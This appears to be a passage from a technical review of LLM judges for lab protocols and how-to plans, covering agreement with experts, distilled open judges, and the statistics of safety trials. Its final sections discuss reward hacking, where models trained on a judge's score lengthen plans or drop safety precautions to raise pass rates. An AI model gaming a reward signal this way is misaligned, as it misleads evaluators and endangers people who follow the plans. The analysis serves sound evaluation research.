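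In *LabCompiler*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a system that repairs faulty laboratory protocols and converts them into instructions for robots and people. To test it, they planted one error in each of 2,000 biology protocols, such as deleting a necessary step or changing an incubation temperature from 37°C to 4°C. Models had to name the type of error and repair the protocol without seeing the original.

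GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each repair with the correct version. They gave two points for a complete repair, one for a partial repair and none for a failure. Eight biologists with three to five years of experience checked 30% of the responses. Two of them scored each response independently, without knowing which model had written it or how the LLM judges had scored it.

Across this and three related scoring tasks, the experts' averages differed from the judges' by −1.6 to +1.8 points on a 100-point scale. This is strong evidence that the judges were neither too strict nor too lenient on average. The agreement is close enough for comparing systems whose scores are ten points apart.

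The averages could still hide many wrong scores on individual protocols. Suppose the experts consider 50 of 100 repairs complete and 50 failed. If the judge reverses 20 scores in each group, its average is the same as the experts', but it is right on only 60 repairs. The paper reports how closely the averages match, but not how often an expert and a judge gave the same response the same score.

The judges also had the correct version of every protocol, and the results for the models that made repairs without it suggest how much harder the task then becomes. GPT-5.6 Sol named the right type of error in 79.6% of the protocols with a missing step, but in only 48.2% of those where a vague instruction, such as "an appropriate amount of buffer", had replaced a clear one. Its repair scores were 39.0 and 26.8 out of 100, respectively. These figures aren't a judge's error rates, because repairing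 an error is harder than noticing it and every protocol in the test contained one. But they are a good reason not to rely on a judge that has no reference, or whose reference has the same gap as the plan.

### Grading one requirement at a time

Sivakumar and colleagues recorded more directly how much each mistake matters. They divided the requirements for each of their 149 tasks into criteria with different weights, and GPT-5.6 Terra graded each criterion separately as 0, 1 or 2. At least two scientists with doctorates had reviewed every task and its criteria.

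Weighted criteria can penalize a ruined sample more than a forgotten label, which a single verdict can't do. But the final score is a weighted sum, so good performance elsewhere can offset a dangerous omission. If the criterion for handling a toxic reagent carries 10% of the weight, an answer that ignores it can still score 90%. It would be safer to fail any answer that misses certain criteria, which specialists would have to choose in advance.

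The study doesn't show how well the grades match an expert's, because Sivakumar and colleagues compared the grader only with another model. On 20 tasks, Claude Opus 5 gave the same grade as the original grader 81.2% of the time, and almost all the other grades differed by one level. The main text reports no significant difference between the graders, but the appendix shows that Claude's scores were 5.7 points higher on average, with an interval from 3.8 to 7.8. The gap was largest, at 10.6 points, for Claude's own answers. Without experts' grades, we can't tell which grader was more accurate.

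### Drilling reports and small numerical differences

In industrial work, two sentences can read almost the same and describe different operations. In *LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text*, Benzine, Sengupta and colleagues studied judges of sentences that another system had generated from sensor data for daily oil and gas drilling reports. In one example, the correct sentence describes the crew lowering a 12¼-inch drilling assembly from 6,213 to 6,401 feet, but the generated sentence gives a 12½-inch tool and a depth of 6,250 to 6,350 feet.

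The researchers compared human experts' ratings with scores from a judge used in three ways. In the first, the judge gave a single overall score. In the second, it scored eight weighted criteria and calculated the total itself. In the third, which the researchers recommend, the judge scored each criterion and a separate program calculated the total.

Only large judges, with about 70 billion parameters or more, applied the rules about numbers and technical terms well. Smaller ones failed even with detailed criteria, and those criteria could make their errors worse. Benzine and colleagues warn against simply replacing an expert with a general-purpose judge. The study covers descriptions of drilling, not instructions, but the same weakness would be serious if a judge had to assess a procedure that differs from a safe one only in a pressure or a dose.

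*DTScribe* (2026) presents software that produces reports about digital twins, which are computer models of physical systems. Its LLM judge gave stable scores that did not match those of human experts. One explanation in the paper is that language models are better at checking whether a source supports a statement than at balancing several criteria in one quality score. Another is that they tend to score polished writing higher. Adding the judge also increased the processing time from 317.5 to 905.1 seconds.

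### What made the difference

Judges agreed most closely with experts when given a list of required items, a correct version or a record of the result. Either a specialist had already done the hardest part, deciding what a good answer must contain, or a log showed what had happened, so the judge only had to find that information in the text.

Afrasyab's judges also had just one criterion, but that wasn't enough by itself. To apply it, they had to notice a missing fact and decide whether it mattered for safety. A checklist written by a specialist can replace that judgment with easier questions, such as whether the answer asks about the child's weight before giving a dose. Writing a checklist takes expert time, but a developer can reuse it for every model and version.

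Checking a plan against a specialist's list of required items works only for hazards that the specialist expects. A list for a fever treatment might include the dose and the interval between doses, but not a drug interaction that nobody considered. A new plan can also introduce a danger that no earlier plan had, and a judge that checks only the list would pass that plan.

### Two models with the same pass rate

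This invented example shows how much a pass rate can hide. Each model writes 10,000 plans, of which 9,000 are sound. The judge passes every sound plan and 20% of the flawed ones, whether or not they are dangerous.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound plans | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Flawed plans that waste time or materials | 980 | 600 |
| Flawed plans that injure the user | 20 | 400 |
| Pass rate | 92% | 92% |
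| Dangerous plans that pass | 4 | 80 |

The benchmark would rank the models as equal, but a user who follows a passing plan has a 1 in 2,300 chance of injury with model A and a 1 in 115 chance with model B. A more accurate judge would not reveal the difference, because even a judge that caught every flaw would give both models 90%. The developer needs to count dangerous plans separately.

The correction methods described earlier don't help either, because they estimate how many plans are flawed, not how severe the flaws are. They could estimate the share of dangerous plans if experts labeled which plans are dangerous. But if only 20 plans in 10,000 are dangerous, a random sample of 200 has about a two-thirds chance of containing none.

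### How many safe trials are enough

A developer might try to measure danger directly by having people follow the plans under supervision. Suppose that 200 people do this independently and nobody is hurt. If the true chance of harm in each trial is p, the chance of such a result is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

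$$(1-p)^{200}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/200}\approx 0.015$$

After 200 trials without an injury, the true injury rate could therefore still be about 1.5%, or 1 in 67. Model B's rate is lower than that, and it would have a 17% chance of completing 200 trials without an injury.

For larger numbers of trials, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without an injury. If one person is hurt, the developer needs about 4,700 trials in total, with no further injuries, to support the same claim.

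The trials also have to test plans like the ones people will receive, which is difficult when a chatbot's plans change from one request to the next. Even if nobody had been hurt in the laboratory trial with 153 novices, a large study of its kind, it could not have ruled out a rate of harm below about 2%. For serious hazards, developers therefore have to rely mostly on experts and simulations.

### Sorting drafts for an expert

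Experts can still save time by using a judge to choose which drafts to read first. Afrasyab's results give a rough idea of how well this could work. All four judges accepted 31 of the 50 answers. A clinician who read only the other 19 would have seen 16 of the 24 answers that the stricter clinician rejected, or 10 of the 15 that the more lenient one rejected. In both cases, reading 38% of the answers would have found two-thirds of those the clinician rejected.

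This is a useful saving if a clinician eventually reads the rest. If the developer releases the other 31 answers without review, a third of the bad answers reach patients. The judge's scores can therefore help decide which answers a clinician reads first, but using them to skip reviewing some answers can be dangerous.

Judges have other low-risk uses, such as finding obvious omissions in a draft before a specialist reviews it, or comparing early versions of a model that nobody outside the company uses. A judge can also compare a revised protocol with an approved one and list the differences for a person to assess. In these uses, a false pass wastes some time but doesn't allow a dangerous plan to reach a user.

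Before a pass can replace an expert's reading, the developer has to know how often the judge passes dangerous errors, not just its average false-pass rate. Suppose a test set contains 190 harmless flaws and 10 dangerous ones, and the judge misses 34 of the harmless flaws and 6 of the dangerous ones. Its average false-pass rate is 20%, similar to How2Judge's, but it misses 60% of the errors that could injure someone.

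Measuring how often a judge misses dangerous plans takes many dangerous examples. To show with 95% confidence that a judge misses fewer than 5% of them, experts would need at least 59 dangerous plans, and the judge would have to catch every one. To show that it misses fewer than 1%, they would need at least 299, again with no misses. If one plan in 1,000 is dangerous, experts would have to read about 59,000 plans from ordinary output to find 59 dangerous ones.

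Researchers can avoid this by planting errors in sound procedures, as Li and colleagues did for LabCompiler, and having specialists confirm that each error is dangerous. But planted errors may be easier to recognize than real ones. In that study, DeepSeek V4 Pro named the right type of error in 50.8% of the protocols with planted errors but only 43.6% of those with mistakes made by student teams. A good test would therefore include real mistakes from accident reports and laboratory records. It would also need enough examples of each hazard, because a judge that recognizes an overdose may still overlook a missing rinse between descaler and bleach.

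## Distilled judges, reproducible scores and inherited errors

A test on planted or real errors describes one version of one judge. If the company behind the judge changes or withdraws the model, the measured error rates no longer apply and nobody can recompute the old scores. Chang et al. and Rahmani et al. therefore distilled their own judges. Each team had GPT-5 (the teacher) judge tens of thousands of plans, then trained a small open model (the student) to return the same verdicts. Anyone with a copy of the student can keep using it for years.

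A commercial judge's scores can change between model versions. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) had the November 2023 version of GPT-4 grade answers that an earlier GPT-4 had graded for another project. The two sets of grades correlated at only 0.74, although differences in the prompts may explain part of the discrepancy.

Cost is a weaker reason to train a small judge than it first appears. GPT-5 costs about $15 for 7,000 verdicts, so using it to score the 50 Olmo snapshots in How2Everything would have cost about $750. At the same price, the small judge's training labels cost about $310, for two GPT-5 runs on each of about 73,000 plans. Rahmani and colleagues' main scores for all 14 configurations would have cost about $410 at this price, though they call GPT-5's cost impractical for large-scale evaluation. Other researchers save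 more because they can use the finished judge without paying for labels again.

### Two training recipes

Both teams started from Qwen3 8B. The last three rows of the table come from the 200 human-labeled plans in each study.

| | How2Judge | StepEval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 verdicts collected | About 73,000 | About 82,000 |
| Filter on the verdicts | Two GPT-5 runs had to agree | None reported |
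| Passes through the training data | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-5's agreement with the human majority | 83.0% | 85.5% |
| Student's agreement with GPT-5 | 90.5% | 92% |
| Student's agreement with the human majority | 80.5% | 82.5% |

The plans for How2Judge came from 14 sources: GPT-5, GPT-4.1, two Gemini models, an older Qwen model and nine snapshots of Olmo 2. Chang and colleagues removed any overlap with the 200 human-labeled plans so the student could not score well on them by memorizing them. Rahmani and colleagues generated their training prompts with the same code that later runs the judge, so StepEval receives the same format in use as in training.

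### What happens to borderline plans

GPT-5 sometimes returns different verdicts when run twice on the same plan. Chang and colleagues kept a training example only if both runs agreed on pass or fail, but they do not report how many examples this removed. That number would help interpret the 90.5%. If GPT-5 gave the same verdict twice on 90% of plans, for instance, a student could match a single run on at most about 95% of them, and part of the student's apparent error would come from GPT-5's inconsistency.

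The filter removes fewer borderline cases than one might expect. The table assumes that the two runs are independent.

| Chance that GPT-5 fails the plan in one run | Chance that the example survives the filter | Surviving examples with the label "fail" |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.5% | 99.7% |
| 80% | 68% | 94% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

When GPT-5 is equally likely to pass or fail a plan, the example still has an even chance of staying in the training data, and its label is then arbitrary. Nothing in the data marks this label as less certain than the label on a plan with an obvious fault. The student therefore learns to give firm verdicts on doubtful plans, and readers can't tell which passes were close. Researchers could avoid this by running GPT-5 several times on each plan and training the student to predict the share of runs that fail it.

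The filter also keeps every mistake that GPT-5 makes consistently. If GPT-5 marks a head-lice treatment as failed in both runs because of a harmless second shampoo, the example stays in the training data and How2Judge learns from it.

It is unclear whether the filter helps overall. StepEval, which reports no filter, matches its teacher slightly more often than the filtered student does, but the two teams used different procedures. A fair test would train two students on the same plans, one with the filter and one without, and compare both students' scores with people's.

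### Why the student needs its own human check

It is tempting to reason that GPT-5 agrees well with people and the student agrees well with GPT-5, so the student must agree well with people. For pass-or-fail verdicts, these two figures set only loose limits. If *e* is the share of plans on which the teacher disagrees with people, and *d* the share on which the student disagrees with the teacher, then

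$$|e-d|\;\le\;\text{student's disagreement with people}\;\le\;e+d$$

GPT-5 disagreed with the human majority on 34 of the 200 plans in How2Everything, and How2Judge disagreed with GPT-5 on 19. How2Judge's agreement with the human majority is therefore between 73.5% and 92.5%. It is highest if all 19 disagreements fall on plans where GPT-5 differed from the majority. Because there are only two possible verdicts, How2Judge then matches the majority on all 19 and differs from it on the other 15. Agreement is lowest if all 19 fall on plans where GPT-5 matched the majority, because How2Judge then differs from the majority on 53 plans.

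A developer who knew only the first two figures could not tell whether the student was better than GPT-5 or nearly ten points worse. Both teams avoided this problem by comparing the student directly with people.

### Inherited errors and new ones

The three agreement figures also show where the student's errors come from, if each team used the same GPT-5 verdicts in both comparisons. How2Judge made 39 errors, and only one combination of counts fits all three figures.

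| Compared with the human majority | How2Judge | StepEval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and the student both right | 154 | 160 |
| Both wrong | 27 | 24 |
| Only the student wrong | 12 | 11 |
| Only GPT-5 wrong | 7 | 5 |

In both studies, about 69% of the student's errors are also GPT-5's errors. More training on GPT-5's verdicts could reduce the errors that only the student makes, but it would probably also introduce some of GPT-5's mistakes that the student currently avoids. To remove the shared errors, researchers would need better labels, from people or from trials.

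The new errors are mostly on flawed plans. The published percentages for sound and flawed plans, taken together, imply that the number of false passes rises from 16 for GPT-5 to 20 for How2Judge, and from 13 to 20 for StepEval. False alarms hardly change, from 18 to 19 and from 16 to 15. With numbers this small, chance could explain much of the increase, but false passes rise in both studies and are the more serious kind of error. An overall loss of two or three points in agreement can therefore hide a larger loss in the ability to detect flaws.

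### The same score from the same text

People who call a score reproducible may mean that the same judge returns the same score for the same text, that a different judge leads to the same conclusion, or that the conclusion holds for new topics and newer models. A fixed open judge directly provides only the first of these.

StepEval runs at a temperature of zero, which makes the model choose the most probable word each time. Repeated runs should therefore give almost identical verdicts, apart from small numerical differences between machines. GPT-5 ran at its default temperature, so its verdicts can vary.

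A fixed judge doesn't make scores reproducible if the texts or the settings change. Two tables in the appendix of How2Everything give different scores for Olmo snapshots with the same name and training step. After midtraining, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scores 24.9% in one table and 21.5% in the other, and an early snapshot from the same run scores 4.1% and 2.1%. The captions don't explain the difference, which could come from new outputs, a different set of test procedures or an earlier version of the judge.

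The larger of these gaps, 3.4 points, is close to GPT-5's 3.7-point lead over Claude 4.5 Opus, so anyone repeating the benchmark needs the original outputs as well as the judge. Rahmani and colleagues release their models' outputs and the judge's verdicts, which lets other researchers check the scores without generating new plans.

A judge with repeatable scores also repeats its errors. If How2Judge passes an apartment plan without a waiting period, it will pass the same plan next year. Repeatability still helps research, because people can find the error, report it and measure how often it occurs.

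### The same conclusion from another judge

Different judges rank models in mostly the same order but differ greatly in how strictly they score. When Chang and colleagues had three judges score the same plans by Qwen3 4B, How2Judge passed 30.3%, GPT-5 27.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 15.7%. All three used the same definition of a critical failure, so the definition does not determine how serious an omission must be to count as one.

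A pass rate therefore means little unless the judge is named. Suppose a company will release a planning assistant once 25% of its plans pass. Qwen3 4B would meet this condition with How2Judge or GPT-5 as the judge but miss it by nine percentage points with Gemini. Only human labels on these plans could show which pass rate is closest to the truth.

How2Judge was more lenient than its teacher, GPT-5, on plans by three small models, with pass rates 3.2 to 6.7 points higher. But on the 200 human-labeled plans, the two judges passed almost the same number, 103 and 100.

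How2Judge and StepEval cannot independently confirm each other's verdicts, because they share a teacher (GPT-5), a base model and most of a prompt. If a second student had the same pattern of errors as How2Judge, but its departures from GPT-5 were unrelated to How2Judge's, both students would be wrong about the same 11% of plans. For two equally accurate judges with unrelated errors, the figure would be only 4%.

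The older study gives an example of this effect. Huang and colleagues trained three judges on the same labels. Two had the same 7-billion-parameter base model but produced their answers differently, and the third was a different type of model, 20 times smaller. On a test of numerical grading, the three judges' grades correlated at 0.95 to 0.98 with one another, but at only about 0.63 with GPT-4's. Their agreement with one another would, on its own, make them seem far more dependable than the comparison with GPT-4 suggests.

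### Earlier open judges

How2Judge and StepEval belong to a line of open judges that began in 2023. PandaLM was trained on GPT-3.5's verdicts on pairs of answers. JudgeLM (2023) was trained on GPT-4's judgments and came in three sizes, from 7 to 33 billion parameters. Prometheus, also trained on GPT-4's grades, learned to apply thousands of written criteria. Their developers shared the motives of today's researchers and also wanted to avoid sending private data to a company.

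These judges did well on tests that resembled their training data and often did badly on others. On its own test, Prometheus had a correlation of 0.86 with the reference grades, higher than GPT-4's 0.74. Huang and colleagues had Prometheus choose the better of two answers in PandaLM's test by grading each answer separately. It was right 45% of the time, compared with 76% for GPT-4.

The four judges in the study also did poorly on pairs in which the wrong answer was more fluent or more detailed. They were right on 17% to 47% of these pairs, depending on the judge and the type of pair, while guessing would give 50%. GPT-4 was right on 64% to 77%. Gemini's apartment plan has the same kind of fault, since it is well written but makes a serious error by leaving out the 30-day wait.

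When Huang and colleagues asked two of the judges to assess a specific quality, such as factual accuracy, the results were about the same as with the original prompt. If How2Judge has this limitation too, a developer could not turn it into a safety judge by adding an instruction to flag dangerous steps, and would need to retrain it with new labels.

These results may not apply directly to the newer judges, because the older ones came from much weaker base models and How2Judge always works in the format it was trained on. Training a model as a judge also need not ruin its other abilities. *JudgeLM* did better than GPT-4 without examples at judging answers about images, a task outside its main training. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on judging tasks was about as good on general tests as the standard version.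 But that model is four times the size of How2Judge, and general tests do not measure how well it judges unfamiliar material.

Huang and colleagues also measured how confident a small judge was in each verdict and sent the less confident half to GPT-4. With JudgeLM as the small judge, average accuracy over four tests rose from 69.7% to 77.5%, close to GPT-4's 78.9%, at half the cost. How2Judge could likewise send plans it scores with low confidence to a stronger judge or a person. This would miss errors the judge makes confidently, and the training filter may have made How2Judge more confident on borderline plans.

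### Newer models and new questions

More recently, in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained three open models to choose the correct one of two answers, using mathematics problems and exam questions from many fields. Some judges learned from answers by older, weaker models and others from answers by newer, stronger ones. The weaker models solved 17% to 26% of the mathematics problems, and the stronger ones solved 42% to 50%.

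Singh and colleagues found that every judge trained on weaker models' mathematics answers was less accurate on stronger models' answers. Outdated training data explains part of this drop. When both kinds of judge were tested on the same answers from stronger models, those trained on stronger models' answers always did better, by up to 7.6 percentage points. Stronger models may also make subtler mistakes, which are harder for any judge to find. The judges trained on stronger models' answers were also about as good on weaker models' answers as the judges trained on those.

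Nearly all the judges were also less accurate on questions absent from their training data than on new answers to questions they had been trained on.

Both findings are relevant to procedures, although Singh and colleagues did not test procedures or give their judges a reference. Nine of How2Judge's 14 sources of training plans are Olmo 2 snapshots, none of which passes more than 41% of the tasks. StepEval gave GPT-5.6 Sol a pass rate of 92.1%, far above the rates of the models available when researchers built the first of these judges. The reference may make a judge less dependent on having seen similar plans, but testing this would require human labels on plans by the newest models.

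StepEval also scores single generated steps. Rahmani and colleagues insert each step into the reference in place of the original step, and StepEval compares the two versions. This design is sensible because any failure must involve the new step. But the annotators in the human check labeled only full plans, so StepEval's error rate on these nearly identical pairs is unknown.

The stable ranking on wikiHow procedures from 2026 supports the stability of the scores more than their accuracy, because the same judge produced the rankings on both old and new procedures. If StepEval scores one model too high, it may do so on both sets.

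Updating the judge would help with newer models, but the new scores would not be comparable with the old ones. Researchers could number each version of the judge, keep the outputs of older models and rescore them with every new version. Rescoring takes little effort with a small judge, and the results of Singh and colleagues suggest that the new version would probably still work on old outputs.

A student judge may also copy its teacher's preference for related models. GPT-5 judged some of its own plans when labeling How2Judge's training data, so any preference for them could have passed into the labels. The ranking stayed the same under judges from Google and Anthropic, which makes a strong preference unlikely. The results from Singh and colleagues can't show whether the preference exists, because both answers in each of their pairs came from the same model. A direct test would compare How2Judge's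 errors on human-labeled plans from GPT-5 and from Claude.

### Training a model on the judge's score

A small judge can also supply rewards for training other models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same task, a program gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes answers with higher rewards more likely. Chang and colleagues trained three small models this way for 1,000 training steps, and each model wrote eight plans per goal. The goals came from a set of 100,000 procedures that they had screened for similarity to the test.

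A plan earned one point if How2Judge passed it and another if its steps had the right number and format. A third reward, worth up to one point, discouraged plans that were too long or too short. Chang and colleagues then had two other judges score the same outputs.

| Model | How2Judge | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 30.3 → 43.5 (+13.2) | 27.1 → 36.3 (+9.2) | 15.7 → 24.8 (+9.2) |
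| Qwen3 8B | 38.5 → 48.6 (+10.1) | 32.6 → 41.4 (+8.8) | 20.1 → 28.1 (+8.0) |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 27.3 → 37.9 (+10.6) | 20.6 → 31.7 (+11.1) | 13.5 → 20.3 (+6.8) |

Five of the six gains under the other judges are smaller than those under How2Judge, but all six are far too large to be explained by chance in which test tasks were chosen. The judges also rank these six versions in the same order, except that Gemini scores the trained Olmo 0.2 points above the untrained Qwen3 8B.

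The same proportional improvement adds fewer points under a stricter judge, so a smaller gain in points does not by itself mean that the model learned to exploit How2Judge. Gemini passed only about half as many of Qwen3 4B's original plans as How2Judge did, so a proportional gain under Gemini would have been about seven points, compared with the actual gain of nine.

How2Judge's pass rate for Qwen3 4B was 3.2 points higher than that of its teacher, GPT-5, before training and 7.2 points higher afterwards. The gap grew by only 1.3 points for Qwen3 8B and shrank slightly for Olmo. Some of Qwen3 4B's improvement therefore probably comes from plans that How2Judge passes but GPT-5 fails.

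Other evidence suggests that the models learned more than a format. Chang and colleagues applied the same reinforcement learning to earlier snapshots of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. A snapshot from 10% of the way through pretraining gained 3.6 points, while the final one gained 20.3. If the training had taught only a format, the early snapshot should have gained nearly as much. This doesn't entirely rule out that the models were exploiting the judge, since a more capable model may also be better at finding what the judge rewards.

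Performance on 12 other tests, including mathematics, programming and logic, changed little after the training. The average changes were between +0.1 and +1.1 points, and the largest single drop was 2.8 points. None of these tests measures whether a procedure works.

### Longer plans as a shortcut

The reward for length depends on *r*, the length of the generated plan divided by the length of the reference:

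$$R(r)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } |r-1|\le 0.2\\[4pt] \exp\left(-5\cdot\dfrac{|r-1|-0.2}{0.8}\right) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A plan up to 20% longer than the reference gets the full point, but one that is 53% longer gets only 0.13. The extra length is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the chance of passing by more than 87 percentage points.

This reward was necessary because plans grew longer and passed more often in preliminary runs without it. Qwen3 8B's plans reached 1.53 times the reference length, and their pass rate under How2Judge was 67.0%, compared with 48.6% with the reward. That would put a small open model one point below GPT-5's 68.0%. Qwen3 4B's plans reached 1.34 times the reference length, and their pass rate was 54.4% instead of 43.5%.

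Longer plans were already more likely to pass in ordinary scoring, with the odds rising by about 1.5% for each extra percentage point of length. Applying this rate to the scores from the runs with length control gives about 68% for Qwen3 8B and 56% for Qwen3 4B, very close to the results. The extra gains are therefore about as large as the association with length would produce, although some of the additional text may have been useful, for example by supplying missing times or quantities. Chang and colleagues report only How2Judge's scores for these runs, so it's unclear whether GPT-5 or Gemini would have rewarded the longer plans as much.

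Scores fell instead when the researchers trained models to imitate the reference procedures. The score of the instruction-following version of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 fell from 30.2% to 22.1%, and its plans became about a quarter shorter. The same association between length and score predicts a fall to about 22%. Chang and colleagues suggest another explanation, that imitating a single text per goal is a different aim from avoiding critical failures. Both could be true, but it's odd that a model should score lower after being trained to copy procedures that the judge treats as guaranteed to work.

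Controlling length removes one shortcut that the researchers already knew about. A model may still learn others, such as confident wording or a style that resembles the references, because a reward for length does not prevent them.

### Why approval by other judges is weaker than a trial

Scores from GPT-5 and Gemini are a useful check for faults peculiar to How2Judge. If the trained models had only learned to exploit a quirk of one small judge, their gains should have largely disappeared under Gemini. But all three judges read the same text, compare it with the same reference and look for the same types of failure, and GPT-5 also supplied How2Judge's training labels. A plan that exploits a weakness in this shared method can score well with all three.

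Precautions may be an example. The judging prompt counts unnecessary or repeated steps as failures, and the reward gives no credit for steps that make a procedure safer. Suppose a model sometimes tells the reader to open the old faucet and check that the water has stopped before removing it. If the reference lacks this step, How2Judge will occasionally fail a plan for including it but rarely fail one for leaving it out. Over thousands of examples, training could teach the model to omit such checks. The pass rate would then rise under every judge that uses this prompt, even though following the plans would cause more flooding.

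The published scores do not show that the plans lost precautions during training. A plumber could count the missing precautions by comparing plans from before and after training, and people following the plans would discover the problems the omissions cause. Another judge with the same instructions would probably score the shorter plans higher.

Such a check requires a large sample. If experts would accept 30% of a model's plans before training and 40% afterwards, they would have to read about 350 plans from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They should not know which version produced each plan, and they should judge it from their own knowledge of the work rather than against the web page. For simple recipes and repairs, volunteers could carry out a similar number of plans. A ten-point gain in the volunteers' success rate would be much better evidence that training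 had improved the instructions than the same gain in scores from a fourth or fifth LLM judge.
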